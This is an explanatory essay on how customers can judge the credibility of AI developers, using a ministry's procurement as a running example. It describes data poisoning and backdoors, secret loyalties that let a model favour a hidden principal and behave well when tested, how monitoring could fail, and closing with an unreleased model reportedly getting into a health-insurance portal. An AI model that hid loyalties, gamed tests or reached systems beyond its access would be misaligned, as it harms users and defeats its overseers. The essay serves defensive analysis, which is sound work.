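# Developer credibility and the verification of who builds powerful AI models

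## What there is to verify about the developer of a powerful AI model

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned to do many kinds of task from large amounts of text, images and other data. Its developer is the organisation that trains it and decides how to release it. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Few organisations can pay that, so governments, companies and private users mostly depend on models that others built. They can see a model's answers but very little of how the developer made, tested and protected it, and for most of that they have only the developer's word. Developer credibility is how far such statements deserve belief, given the developer's record, its incentives and what others can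 check.

Suppose a transport ministry wants a model to read contractors' reports, draft tenders and write code for its traffic signals. A reseller offers one with a safety report from the developer. Before signing, an official asks who made the model, whether the developer did the safety work it describes, and whether the model that ministry staff will use next month is the one the testers examined.

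These questions concern the developer's identity, its practices and the integrity of the model, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others. The reseller may name the right developer, but the developer may have skipped half the tests in its report. Or the developer may have run every test, but the reseller has since swapped in a cheaper model to save on computing. Or the tests were run and the model is exactly the one tested, but the developer turns out to belong to someone the ministry would never have allowed to work on its traffic signals.

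Model integrity also covers more than the official's question about it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, borrow the term from information security and use it to mean that nobody has secretly, or without authority, changed the model, its training data or the equipment that trains and runs it. Comparing the tested model with the running one reveals only changes made after the tests. An earlier change would be in both copies, so the ministry could get a truthful yes to the official's question and still have a compromised model.

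### From training to the ministry's screen

The developer trains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each of the model's internal nodes affects the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the work into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model on narrower material, often by rewarding desired outputs and penalising others. The developer can use this stage to teach the model to refuse, for example, requests for help with chemical weapons. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it.

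Hardly anyone uses a model's weights on their own. The developer builds a system around them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Some safety measures are in these added parts, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests. A company that removes the filter changes what the ministry gets, even if the weights stay the same.

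A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, or it can keep them and let customers send requests to machines that it or its partners run. Either way, the model usually keeps changing after release, because developers fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of data) and connect it to new sources of information. The model may therefore change within months of a customer signing a contract for it.

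Several other companies stand between the developer and the ministry. A compute provider rents out the chips on which the developer trains. A provider runs the finished model for customers, and may be the developer itself, a cloud company, or a reseller like the ministry's. Other companies adapt someone else's model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call them downstream developers and include anyone from a lone programmer to a multinational. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training, and adapting models is common. When they wrote, the model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of which looked like modified versions of older ones.

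If a software firm has fine-tuned the ministry's model on transport regulations, an honest account of who made it names at least the firm and the original developer. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a similar case, a healthcare app whose maker fine-tunes another organisation's language model, and counts at least four contributors to the product. A flaw in the original developer's next update can spread to the app and to everything else built on the same model.

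The wider network is large. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 large model companies, used software to extract business relationships from over 13,000 public documents, and found about 9,700 organisations. About 4,500 remain after excluding those that appear only once or twice, and the method does not capture private deals. The network is also complicated because one organisation often holds several roles. OpenAI does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot, and some cloud companies both rent out chips and train their own models.

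Knowledge about a model does not pass reliably along this chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users understand best what they will do with a model, and so what is at stake if it fails, but they may know nothing of the weaknesses that people earlier in the chain have already found. Williams and colleagues point out that a downstream developer may have only partial knowledge of the model it is changing, and that the original developer cannot foresee every change. Because nobody in the chain has complete knowledge, an official who has to rely on the reseller for answers may get incomplete ones.

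### Four ways a developer can fail

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what AI safety can learn from personnel security, lists four dimensions of trustworthiness in people: benign intentions, integrity, competence, and consistency in keeping promises. The list applies fairly well to businesses. A malicious developer lacks benign intentions, a dishonest one lacks integrity, and a careless one lacks competence or consistency. The list fits infiltration badly because it describes a single person, while a developer is many people, and one of them or an intruder can betray an otherwise sound organisation.

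A dishonest developer makes false statements about its work, even if it wishes no one harm. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, expect competitive pressure alone to tempt developers into under-reporting how much training went into a model and how many unplanned changes they made to get it working. They also describe a worse kind of cheating, in which the developer builds a model to do well on known tests and behave differently in use. Volkswagen did much the same with diesel cars that passed emissions tests but polluted on the road. Banerjee and Aarne cite that fraud, along with Theranos and Enron, as a precedent for what company leaders do when nobody holds them to account.

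The damage from a false claim grows with the model's capabilities. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. If one of them had falsely claimed to have added the safeguards, governments would have made plans that relied on protection that did not exist.

**Malice** means that the developer, or whoever directs it, intends to use the model against the people who rely on it. Banerjee and Aarne give examples for a government customer: intelligence software that consistently underestimates an adversary, briefings that favour a foreign power's interests, a coding tool that leaves security holes in critical infrastructure, and a military drone that will not engage targets with a certain marking. A malicious developer could even deliberately build in a secret loyalty, meaning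 an undisclosed disposition to advance one actor's interests. The developer is well placed to do this because it controls the training data, the tests and the report on them.

Some AI systems already show a milder slant. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) found that some play down controversies about the companies that created them more than those about other companies. They compare this with the companies' own promises, including OpenAI's rule that its assistant must not steer users by selective emphasis. The slant may well have an innocent cause, but a ministry that asks its model to compare AI suppliers would still want to know who made the model.

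**Infiltration.** An infiltrated developer may be honest and still be wrong about its own model. Some attacks need no access to the company, because developers gather much of their pre-training data from the public internet, where anyone can plant text. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that fed the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and that users could afterwards get round the model's safeguards. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. However, an attacker cannot be sure that planted text will survive the developer's filters.

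An insider has a better chance of tampering with a model than an outsider does. Insiders can study the filters, slip examples into the post-training data, which mostly come from private sources, or replace the finished weights with a poisoned set. The developer can guard against a swap fairly simply by computing a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and comparing it at each stage. There are far fewer defences against executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as legitimate business, making it hard to tell infiltration from malice.

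Banerjee and Aarne imagine a scenario, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of a leading coding model so that it writes subtle flaws into American software. The developer finds out nine months after the attack on US infrastructure, and by then nobody can separate safe code from poisoned code in any system that programmers have updated in the meantime. The scenario is fictional, but a compromised developer is a security problem on a different scale from a compromised bank because so many customers rely on one model.

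**Carelessness** may be the most common failure. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a structural conflict of interest inside the companies. The people who judge whether a model is safe enough work under the same release deadlines as everyone else and may face pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. A careless developer of a very capable model could release it without noticing that it helps with cyberattacks, or protect the weights so poorly that criminals steal them.

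Downstream developers can also make a model less safe through carelessness. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. The software firm that taught the ministry's model about transport regulations might have done this. Williams and colleagues admit, however, that verifiable cases of concrete harm from downstream changes are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular modification.

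The four failures can look the same to the ministry. A security hole in the traffic-signal code may be there because the developer lied about its tests, because the developer wanted the hole, because a spy did, or because language models make mistakes. The attackers in the 2028 scenario rely on this and keep their flaws about as frequent as the ordinary errors in AI-written software. But the failures need different remedies. Outside testers help a careless developer, and better security helps one infiltrated by a spy. Neither does much about a developer that means harm and chooses what to show the testers.

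### Verification, evaluation and audit

Brundage and colleagues give separate definitions of verification, evaluation and audit, terms that people use loosely. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or describing the properties of a model or the organisation behind it, whether or not anyone has made a claim about them. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to non-public information.

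The ministry could do some of this itself. Its staff could evaluate the model by feeding it 500 old contractor reports and counting the errors. If the developer says a laboratory spent three weeks testing the model, they could call the laboratory. Its confirmation would verify that claim, but not that the tests were any good. An audit would require the right to read the laboratory's unpublished results, inspect the training records and question the developer's employees, and no single customer is likely to get that.

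Evaluations, verification and audits can each mislead in different ways. A model can do well on an evaluation because the developer prepared it for the test. Verification checks individual claims, and a developer can choose to make only claims that are true but irrelevant. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early report on how developers could make claims that others can check, describes verifiable claims as only one part of trustworthy development. An audit can mislead if the auditor has too little access or independence.

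Sources with more access to a developer tend to be less independent of it. Brundage and colleagues observe that a company's own statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility because the company has an interest in the answer, while outsiders may be free of that interest but usually cannot see enough. Publishing everything would not fully solve this problem. Aguirre and Millet explain that running the same code on the same data twice can produce different weights, so an outsider who has all the code and data, and the money to repeat the training, still cannot prove that a particular model was trained with them.

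An audit finding can also stop being true after the audit. A dishonest provider may replace a correctly certified model with a different one the next day, and users would be unable to tell. Even when a company is honest, findings go out of date as its developers adjust the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues say this happens within days or weeks, and they want audit findings to carry explicit conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

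### What a verified name is good for

A developer's identity looks easy to verify, and websites have long had ways to prove who runs them. An Extended Validation certificate is an electronic document that ties a website to a legal entity by name, address, place of incorporation and registration number. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the rules for issuing one. Its *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) state that the certificate does not warrant that the company is actively doing business, obeys the law, is honest or is safe to deal with.

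The same is true of developers. Anyone could have confirmed the names and addresses of Volkswagen, Theranos and Enron, which all deceived regulators or investors. Even if the ministry establishes beyond doubt which company trained its model, it still won't know whether that company ran its tests.

Verifying a developer's identity gives its customers someone to hold responsible. The CA/Browser Forum expects a verified identity to help the police investigate, contact or take legal action against a company, and to make some kinds of fraud harder. A ministry that knows who developed its model can sue the developer, exclude it from later tenders and look up how it treated earlier customers. A developer that cannot abandon its name also has more to lose by lying. Verifying identity helps only if a court can reach the developer or the developer cares about its reputation, and it does little against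 a hostile state.

It also matters whose name the ministry has, because its contract is with the reseller. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how European law spreads duties along the chain. It says the EU AI Act treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, meaning the party that must answer for it, and the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to the makers of defective software and components. But recording the reseller as the owner of the finished system does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. If the hole in the traffic-signal code goes back to pre-training, the official will need the name of the company that did the pre-training, and she should get it before she signs.

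## Theory: how far testing a model can replace trust in its developer

Once the ministry knows which company trained its model, the official has to decide how much to believe of what the company says about it. Testing the model might let her avoid that decision, since a model that works well and does no harm is useful whoever made it. Whether testing can replace trust depends on what the developer knows that she doesn't, and on how easily a bad developer could pass her tests.

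### When the seller knows more than the buyer

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates the problem of hidden information with the example of used cars. Owners know whether their car is good or bad (a "lemon"), but buyers cannot tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. Because that price reflects average quality, it is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of fairly good cars drop out as well.

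In his worked example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could leave both sides better off. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars average 0.5, so a typical one is worth 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. The same problem occurs at every other price, so nobody trades.

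Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the honest business that cheats drive out. Dishonest AI developers could similarly drive out honest ones. If customers cannot tell a developer that spends three months on safety tests from one that only claims to have done so, the honest developer gains no advantage over its competitor from the tests.

In some ways the ministry is worse off than a car buyer. Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, but a careless or infiltrated developer may believe that a bad model is good. A driver also soon notices a bad gearbox, whereas Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* that users often cannot check the quality of an AI system even after using it.

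Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract the problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, a brand name lets disappointed customers punish the seller by going elsewhere, and a licence shows buyers that somebody has checked. An outside audit is the nearest thing to a licence for an AI developer. Guarantees and brands work only once someone notices a failure, so they protect the ministry better against a model that makes obvious mistakes than against one that occasionally leaves a security hole.

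Good developers could also prove how good they are. Economists have long argued that if proof costs nothing, the best sellers will provide it, and the next best will follow so that buyers do not mistake them for the worst, until buyers can infer that any seller who offers no proof is bad. According to Erlei and colleagues, this often fails in practice because sellers publish only the favourable facts or make the information too complicated to follow. An AI developer can likewise publish only its favourable test scores.

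### Signals that a dishonest developer would avoid

A developer that cannot prove its claims may still be able to make them credible. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, starts from the fact that people with a known reason to bluff cannot convince others just by talking. They have to do something that a bluffer would probably be unwilling to do. Any developer can write that it takes safety seriously, so the ministry learns nothing from the statement. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, treat this loss of information as a further harm of dishonesty, because liars make everyone's statements unconvincing.

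CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in a 2023 brief and described four ways a signal can be costly. A developer can tie its hands with a public promise to test its models, which does it little harm unless it breaks the promise. It can sink money into something at the outset, such as a large testing facility. It can accept ongoing costs, for example by letting others keep checking how it uses its chips. Or it can pay at the start for something that may earn the money back, such as a model whose inner workings are easier to interpret.

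Some signs of a developer's honesty are more convincing than others. A dishonest developer with enough money could build a testing facility and ignore the results, and a public promise is risky to break only if outsiders can find out. Continuing checks are probably the most convincing, because a dishonest developer would have to get past them repeatedly.

A developer that sends no costly signal may still have good intentions. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that safe development may be a collective action problem, in which even well-meaning companies cannot afford better practices. Armstrong and colleagues' 2016 model of technological races shows how this could happen. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety means slower progress. Each can improve its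 chance of winning by cutting safety a little, but this encourages the others to cut theirs. *Both eyes open* (2023) adds regulators to a similar model. Companies that always work safely are still at a disadvantage, but unsafe work becomes less profitable when regulators catch it more often.

The companies in these models skimp on safety but do not lie about it. In practice, a developer has a motive to lie when outsiders cannot check its safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. A developer that falsely claims to have run the tests can charge as much as one that ran them, without delaying its release.

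Competition can favour safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of the safety it creates. The result covers everyday errors, such as unqualified legal advice, but not catastrophic risks. It assumes that the firms know how much the supplier has spent on safety when they negotiate the fee. The ministry does not know how much the developer has spent, so its reseller has no reason to pay the developer extra for careful work that no customer can see.

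Governments cannot count on developers to volunteer the missing information either. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expects AI companies' voluntary arrangements for sharing information with the US government to prove insufficient as transparency becomes more expensive for the companies.

### How much a passed test should change the ministry's mind

Suppose the ministry believes, before any testing, that 90% of developers are honest. It uses a test that 98% of honest developers pass. Dishonest developers know roughly what the testers look for, and 80% of them pass too. With these invented numbers, a pass raises the probability that a developer is honest from 90% to about 92%.

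Out of 1,000 developers, 900 are honest, and 882 of those pass. 80 of the 100 dishonest developers also pass. So 882 of the 962 developers that pass are honest, or about 92%. The ministry was already 90% sure, so it has learned little. If a stricter test lets only 20 of the dishonest developers through, 882 of the 902 that pass are honest, or about 98%.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which says how to update a probability on new evidence. For the lenient test it reads:

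P(honest, given a pass) = (0.90 × 0.98) / (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.80) ≈ 0.92

A test's value depends mainly on how rarely dishonest developers pass it. Making the lenient test fairer to honest developers would barely help, since even if all of them passed, a pass would still raise the estimate only to about 92%. Repeating the test would help slowly, because the ministry would need eight independent passes to learn as much as it would from one pass on the strict test. The results probably wouldn't be independent, because a developer that has prepared its model for one test has probably prepared it for similar ones.

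A failure on the lenient test is more informative than a pass. Before the test, a developer is nine times as likely to be honest as dishonest. The test fails 18 honest developers and 20 dishonest ones, so a developer that fails is slightly more likely to be dishonest than honest. Even a poor test can therefore give the ministry a good reason to investigate a developer further, although it cannot show that a developer is honest.

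Erlei and colleagues tested how well people cope with this kind of evidence. They asked 330 people to judge skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and paid them for correct answers. For each of 30 decisions, participants could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or "lemons", 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy label for each system, which was high for all the good systems and a third of the lemons.

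If three of the ten systems are lemons, a system with a high label has a 7 in 8 chance of being good, by Bayes' rule. If nine are lemons, the chance is only 1 in 4, although the label is just as accurate. The participants' results followed the same pattern. Those who saw labels earned clearly more than those who saw none when three or six of the ten systems were lemons, but not when nine were. Participants who saw labels chose better systems to hand decisions to, but did not hand over more decisions.

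One group faced nine lemons but saw enough information to identify the good system with certainty. They still handed over only 58% of their decisions, which suggests that good evidence about a system does not automatically make people rely on it. The experiment probably overstates how well labels would work in real markets, because the researchers fixed the share of lemons with a high label at one third, while a real dishonest developer would try to get its own model a high label.

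### A program that passes almost every test

In some cases, dishonest developers pass the test nearly every time. Thompson (1984) described one such case in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture on receiving the Turing Award in computer science. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the form that a computer runs. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the program that checks users' passwords, it added a second password that only he knew.

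Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have spotted this change. But a compiler is itself a program that a compiler must translate, so Thompson added a second change. Whenever the altered compiler translated a compiler's source code, it inserted both changes into the translated program. He could then delete both changes from the source code. Other people could read the source code of both programs, find nothing wrong, translate it themselves and still get a login program that let Thompson in. Testing the login program would not have helped much either, because it accepted the right passwords and refused every wrong one except his.

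Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He opens the lecture by suggesting that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that it contains nothing harmful. He somewhat overstated the problem for compilers. A reader's note on an annotated copy of the lecture points to a later PhD dissertation that describes a countermeasure.

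Much of the argument carries over to AI models. An inspector who reads all of a model's training data and code still does not know exactly what the finished model will do. Testers will find a hidden behaviour only if they happen to try what triggers it. Developers also increasingly use models to help build later models, so a hidden behaviour could pass from one model to the next, as it can when one compiler translates another.

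The analogy fails because a model's developer knows less about what is in the model than a programmer knows about a program. Thompson wrote his changes line by line and knew what they would do. Banerjee and Aarne stress that an AI model learns its behaviour from data instead of following written instructions. Outsiders can scan a model for some kinds of tampering if they can download its weights, but nobody, including the developer, can read weights as a programmer reads source code. An honest developer may therefore not know about a flaw in its own model, so trusting a model's developer is worth less than trusting a program's author. Attackers also cannot be sure that training will produce exactly the behaviour they want, or that the behaviour will survive when the developer trains the model further.

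Thompson's moral is also of little practical use to the ministry. A programmer who distrusts a small program can write another one from scratch, but the ministry cannot afford to train its own model. Even developers don't totally create their frontier models, in Thompson's sense, because they rely on text that strangers have put on the internet.

### Secret loyalties

The closest AI equivalent of Thompson's password is a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "principal" for the actor whose interests the model advances. The principal may be a state, a company, an executive or anyone else with the means to compromise a model. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, their summary of the paper, specifies that a secret loyalty must be deliberate, so a model that favours somebody because of a quirk in its training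 data does not count.

They sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from loyalties that do nothing until a particular trigger appears to those that make the model look for opportunities in every interaction. Action-space breadth is the range of things the model may do for its principal, from a single action that the attacker fixed in advance to whatever the model judges would help most.

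Suppose the principal is a construction firm that bids for the ministry's contracts. A loyalty that is narrow on both dimensions might make the model add the same sentence praising the firm to any report that contains a certain project number. A loyalty that is broad on both would make the model consider the firm's interests in everything it wrote. The model might leave out a rival's best argument in one document and propose a tender requirement that only the firm can meet in another. Testers would have to guess the project number to discover the narrow loyalty. They would have more chances to notice the broad one, but each act could pass for an ordinary judgement, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave well during it.

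Banerjee and Aarne doubt that anyone can yet create the broadest kind, a model that schemes for an attacker without a trigger. They think current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to do this, though models may acquire them in the near future. They worry least about a general political slant, because standard evaluations reveal it fairly easily.

Kwon and colleagues think researchers should start work now because people already give models so much responsibility. Models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, help choose military targets and write much of the software that companies use. Each new responsibility makes secret influence over a model more valuable. Public criticism and competition may restrain a developer that openly tells its model to favour someone, but they cannot restrain a loyalty that nobody knows about. Outside tests have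 also missed hidden dispositions that researchers planted in research models.

The paper's example from a model in public use is weaker evidence. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to look up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this and that the behaviour arose from information the model had about its origins. If that is true, Grok 4 did not have a secret loyalty by the paper's definition. The case still shows that a widely used model can defer to one person without its developer announcing it, but this behaviour was discovered, and a carefully hidden loyalty might not be.

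Kwon and colleagues say the threat can be addressed because a secret loyalty always has a particular beneficiary. Testers can put a model in situations where a suspected beneficiary has something at stake, repeat the test with comparable people or companies, and look for differences. Kwon and colleagues want developers to include such tests in their internal audits and to limit everyone's access to the training process, including executives' access. They advise governments to buy models from several suppliers and to get the tools for testing a model from someone other than its supplier, since an attacker who can tamper with a model may also be able to tamper with the software that monitors it.

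### The defenders' advantages

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026), Banerjee agrees that the danger is real and probably only a few years away, but argues that defenders have structural advantages. He sets three conditions for catastrophic harm. The attacker must be able to train in the loyalty it wants, the model must be able to hide that loyalty, and the model must be capable enough, and in the right places, to act on it.

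He thinks attackers can already meet the first condition or soon will. He expects models to meet the capability condition once they can do AI research on their own, because a disloyal model could then pass its disloyalty on to its successors without further help, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor. He is least sure about concealment. Developers can watch a model's written reasoning and cut off its private channels of communication, which nobody can do to a human spy, but these measures may stop working as models become more intelligent.

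Banerjee's comparison is with misalignment, in which a model picks up harmful aims that nobody intended. He gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against:

- The method for creating a loyalty might also reveal how to detect it, since defenders could try the method themselves and study the results. Banerjee calls this a weak claim.
- An attacker would probably have to instruct an AI research system in ordinary language, so defenders could monitor what people write to such systems.
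- A loyalty in one company's model is unlikely to be in another company's, so models from different companies can check each other's work.
- Once defenders have traced a loyalty to its author, they can dismiss, prosecute or shut out that person. This works less well against a state.
- The list of likely principals is short. Banerjee counts about 25 important ones, mainly senior officials and company leaders, and 500 to 2,000 more if he includes every insider with access to the training process.

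The advantages are less useful to the ministry than to the developer. Only the developer can read what its staff write to its research systems, and few outsiders have enough computing power to repeat a suspected attack. Banerjee worries most about attacks by company leaders and states, and company leaders can often override the security controls meant to stop them. The ministry could test the model for loyalty to the people on Banerjee's list, but that list would not include a construction firm seeking road contracts.

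The ministry can make better use of cross-checking. It could give the same tender to models from three developers and have a person look into any disagreement, which would make it harder for one disloyal model to go unnoticed. This fails if a single attacker has reached all three developers. It also fails if one company's models become so much better than the rest that no other model can check them, which Banerjee considers more likely than not. Resellers often build different products on the same original model, so the ministry would first have to confirm that its three suppliers are not selling it the same model under different names.

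## Documents: developers' public claims compared with their conduct

Developers publish safety policies, test results and promises to governments, and the official can compare these with what the developers went on to do. This is cheaper than paying for three models and someone to compare their answers, so she can try it first. Researchers have already done part of this work by scoring developers on their published documents.

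### Scoring what developers publish

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to have testers attack their models (red-teaming), to protect unreleased weights and to report their models' limitations. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether they kept these promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence in the companies' own publications.

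The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Leaks, press reports and other people's analysis did not count. Two team members separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. For example, one indicator is whether a company advances privacy, and most large companies can point to something they do that advances it.

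The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats.

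A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence. The company may still protect its weights and have good reasons not to describe how. Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything. The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material there.

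Wang and colleagues did not rely on answers from the companies, but they mention a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* who had asked the first seven signatories about their progress in 2024. Six replied, and she found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose, whether or not they promised to. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others build on.) The index's 100 indicators cover the data and computing power that went into a model, the model's properties and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition. An average can also fall when an index adds companies or changes its questions, so the drop doesn't show that every developer became more secretive.

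Developers tend to publish their test results but say too little about their methods and about whether the test questions were in the training data, in which case a model may have memorised the answers. Developers of open models scored above average on the index, as did companies that mainly sell to other businesses, companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and companies that prepared their own transparency reports. The last result suggests that scores partly reflect a willingness to do the paperwork.

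The most recent scores are in the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, and gave it to seven outside experts. The experts graded each area from A+ (4.3) to F (0) and chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

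Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+ (2.66). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed, with Mistral last on 0.33. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's 35-question survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. xAI did not answer, for the first time since the index began.

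Four developers appear in both the White House study and the AI Safety Index. Their order is almost the same in both, but their marks look very different.

| Developer | White House commitments (evidence to end of 2024) | AI Safety Index (evidence to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 76.7% | C (2.01) |
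| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) |

I think most of the gap comes from the rubrics.

A company earned a White House point by publishing evidence that met a minimum standard, while the index's reviewers judged whether its practices were good enough. A company with a published but inadequate plan can therefore do well in the White House scoring and badly in the index. The reviewers also had more evidence, because the institute gave them press reports as well as company documents. For example, they found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

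The index also rewards agreement with a particular view of AI. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. A customer who thinks these indicators are irrelevant cannot remove their effect from the grade, because the reviewers choose their own weightings and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The ministry would learn more from the evidence on the security of model weights or outside testing than from a company's overall grade.

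### When a developer rewrites its promise

Several of these indicators concern safety policies, in which developers set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the precautions each one required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level.

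The company dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned a lot in over two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a summary on the website AI Productivity, gives two more specific reasons: the capability thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than Anthropic expected, and earlier versions had mixed up what the company would do alone with what it thought the whole industry should do.

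The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the industry, then separately sets out a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety goals. It also provides for regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. An appendix covers the commitments that relate to competitors.

Holden Karnofsky defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from hard commitments, but pointed out that it had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that Anthropic might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

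The AI Safety Index's reviewers were more critical, saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. They complained of a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic reverse its change. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took the findings to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

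Karnofsky's defence shows that Anthropic did not break its own rules, but also that the original pledge was weaker than it looked. Competitors were always likely to refuse similar commitments, and a pause would have hurt Anthropic most if they did, so the pledge was least reliable when outsiders most needed it. But Anthropic announced the change and published the new text, so customers could find out about it. They would have found it much harder to catch a developer that left its pledge in place and quietly ignored it.

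Developers can also revise their policies faster than customers are likely to reread them. Anthropic's changelog lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February and July 2026. Some of these revisions may well have been improvements. If the ministry wants to rely on a developer's policy, its contract should name the version and specify what happens if the developer weakens the policy.

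### What OpenAI told Australia, and when

A developer's candour is easiest to judge when the developer learns something damaging that nobody else knows. OpenAI was in that position in August 2026, when it reviewed incidents from its training work and discovered that on 18 June one of its unreleased models had got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system.

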